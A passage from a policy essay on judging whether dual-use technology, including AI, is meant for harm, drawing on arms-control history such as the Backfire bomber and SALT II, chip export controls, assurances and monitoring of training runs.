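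Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponisation as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or an "objective immediate capability" to do so, partly because intent is difficult to prove. A model that can design new pathogens would count as weaponised whatever its developer intended, while a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not. The definition is a sensible trigger for regulation because it lets officials act on what they can measure. But "weaponised" is a confusing label for a finding because it sounds as though somebody did it on purpose, so an assessor who uses the definition should say which part of it the system met.

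Another objection, which Kot (2025) makes in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, is that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. If a government can command private companies, and its civilian and military industries are closely linked, foreigners will find it harder to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian. Kot uses this to explain American export policy. From the 1990s the United States approved dual-use sales to China for civilian users and refused those that would significantly help the army. As the line between civilian and military users blurred, Washington lost confidence in this policy, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country.

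Kot is describing how American officials reason, and rightly warns against treating China and the United States as pure opposites. A Chinese analyst applying Kot's test to America would surely have noticed the Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. A country's institutions affect how likely the state is to take over a company's model, but they can't show what a particular model was made for. A rule based on institutions alone treats a hospital's chips the same way as an army's.

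Vaynman and Volpe think governments can make military AI easier to recognise. Rockets are an encouraging precedent. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos and launched its spacecraft from well-known open sites, so American analysts could tell them apart. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that requires military systems to carry distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets.

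A silo is hard to fake, but a state with a secret military system could easily leave off the watermark and would do so. The absence of a mark would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Watermarks could still help with systems that states are willing to declare, and they might make it more embarrassing to be caught with an undeclared one.

### The Backfire bomber

Governments often have to act before they know what the other side intends. In the 1970s, the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, nearly held up the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II). The treaty limited weapons that could reach one superpower from the other, so if the Backfire could do that, every aircraft would count against the Soviet total.

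The Soviet Union said the Backfire was a medium-range bomber for use in Europe, in Asia and against ships. American agencies disagreed about its range. The US Air Force and the DIA estimated that it could reach the United States on some flight profiles, particularly if it refuelled in the air or flew one way and landed in a third country such as Cuba. The CIA estimated a shorter range.

A better range estimate would not have settled the plane's purpose, because a bomber needs a long range to hunt aircraft carriers far out in the Atlantic from Soviet bases. Whether it was meant to attack carriers or America, it would probably have been able to reach part of America on a one-way trip. Training, bases and tanker aircraft were better evidence of its purpose, and the Soviet Union had few tankers.

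The negotiators did not settle the question. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Jimmy Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not enable the Backfire to operate at intercontinental distances, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not increase its production rate. Brezhnev confirmed that the rate was no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty, and the Backfire was not counted in the treaty's totals.

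The promise about refuelling was weaker than the production cap, because mechanics can refit a refuelling probe much faster than diplomats can respond. American satellites could watch the factory and the airfields to check the cap, which also limited the damage if Brezhnev was lying. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could add at most 150 Backfires in five years, whatever it meant to do with them.

Critics in Washington thought Carter had left a strategic bomber out of the treaty's limits. They had a point, since 150 bombers is a large force. The Senate never ratified SALT II, although both countries largely kept to its limits for several years. The superpowers used a similar solution in 1991, when a Soviet declaration alongside the START treaty capped the number of Backfires and repeated the promise about range.

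### Choosing precautions when intent is unknown

A government or company can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile without deciding whether the other side is hostile. It needs a rough probability of the harm, the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of somebody disabling Oslo's buses, which would cost 500 million kroner. The expected loss is 10 million kroner, so a firewall that costs 3 million and stops most such attacks is worth buying. But a 2% chance is far too low to justify accusing the manufacturer of sabotage.

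The tubes could have been handled this way. Seizing a shipment kept the tubes out of both centrifuges and rockets, so nobody had to know which Iraq wanted them for. An invasion does so much harm and is so hard to reverse that it needs far better evidence of intent, and the evidence from the tubes suggested that they were for rockets.

Limits on capability suit dangers too great to respond to afterwards. For AI, governments can restrict large training runs or the weapons that a model would control. Counting armed drones is easier than determining what each one's software is for, and a cap on their number still applies if the software changes. But limits on computing power also restrict medicine and weather forecasting. Limits on use, such as a ban on strikes without human approval, do not restrict civilian work, but outsiders usually discover a breach only after it happens.

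An assurance is weak if a government gives up nothing by making it, because honest and dishonest governments will both make it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government can "tie its hands" by making a promise that it would suffer for breaking, such as a public one that would damage its reputation. It can also offer what the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared act difficult or impossible. A foreclosure guarantee is stronger because it changes what the government can do, so it doesn't depend on what the government wants. Patell and Guest admit that the most effective versions for AI rely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

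Monitoring can help others notice a change of plan sooner, though it can't reveal intent directly. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Each could keep building and would get some warning. Daley points out that no instrument can determine how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley also warns that better analysis lets a monitor infer more secrets from the same data, so improving monitoring can make a state less willing to accept it.

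Precautions can also make the other side more suspicious, because it will look for evidence of intent in them. American officials described the 2022 chip controls as a limit on China's army, but Kot quotes a semiconductor expert who told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

### Why intent can change faster than capability

The Soviet Union took years to design and build the Backfire bomber, but a new leader could have changed its mission quickly. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Theories of signalling usually assume that a government's character stays fixed, so that a costly promise today shows how it will behave later. But officials are replaced by people who want different things, and those who stay may want more once they have the power to take it. A sincere assurance can therefore turn out to be false. Karl Mueller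 makes the same point about positive inducements in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, and suggests that they work best when the benefits last only as long as the good behaviour.

Intentions can change faster than capabilities, but software narrows the gap because its owner can also update it in an afternoon. The physical parts of an AI system, such as the data centre, the stock of chips, the drones and their explosives, change more slowly. A planner who doesn't trust the other side's intentions, or expects them to change, will get more lasting protection from limits on these physical parts than from any finding about the model's purpose.
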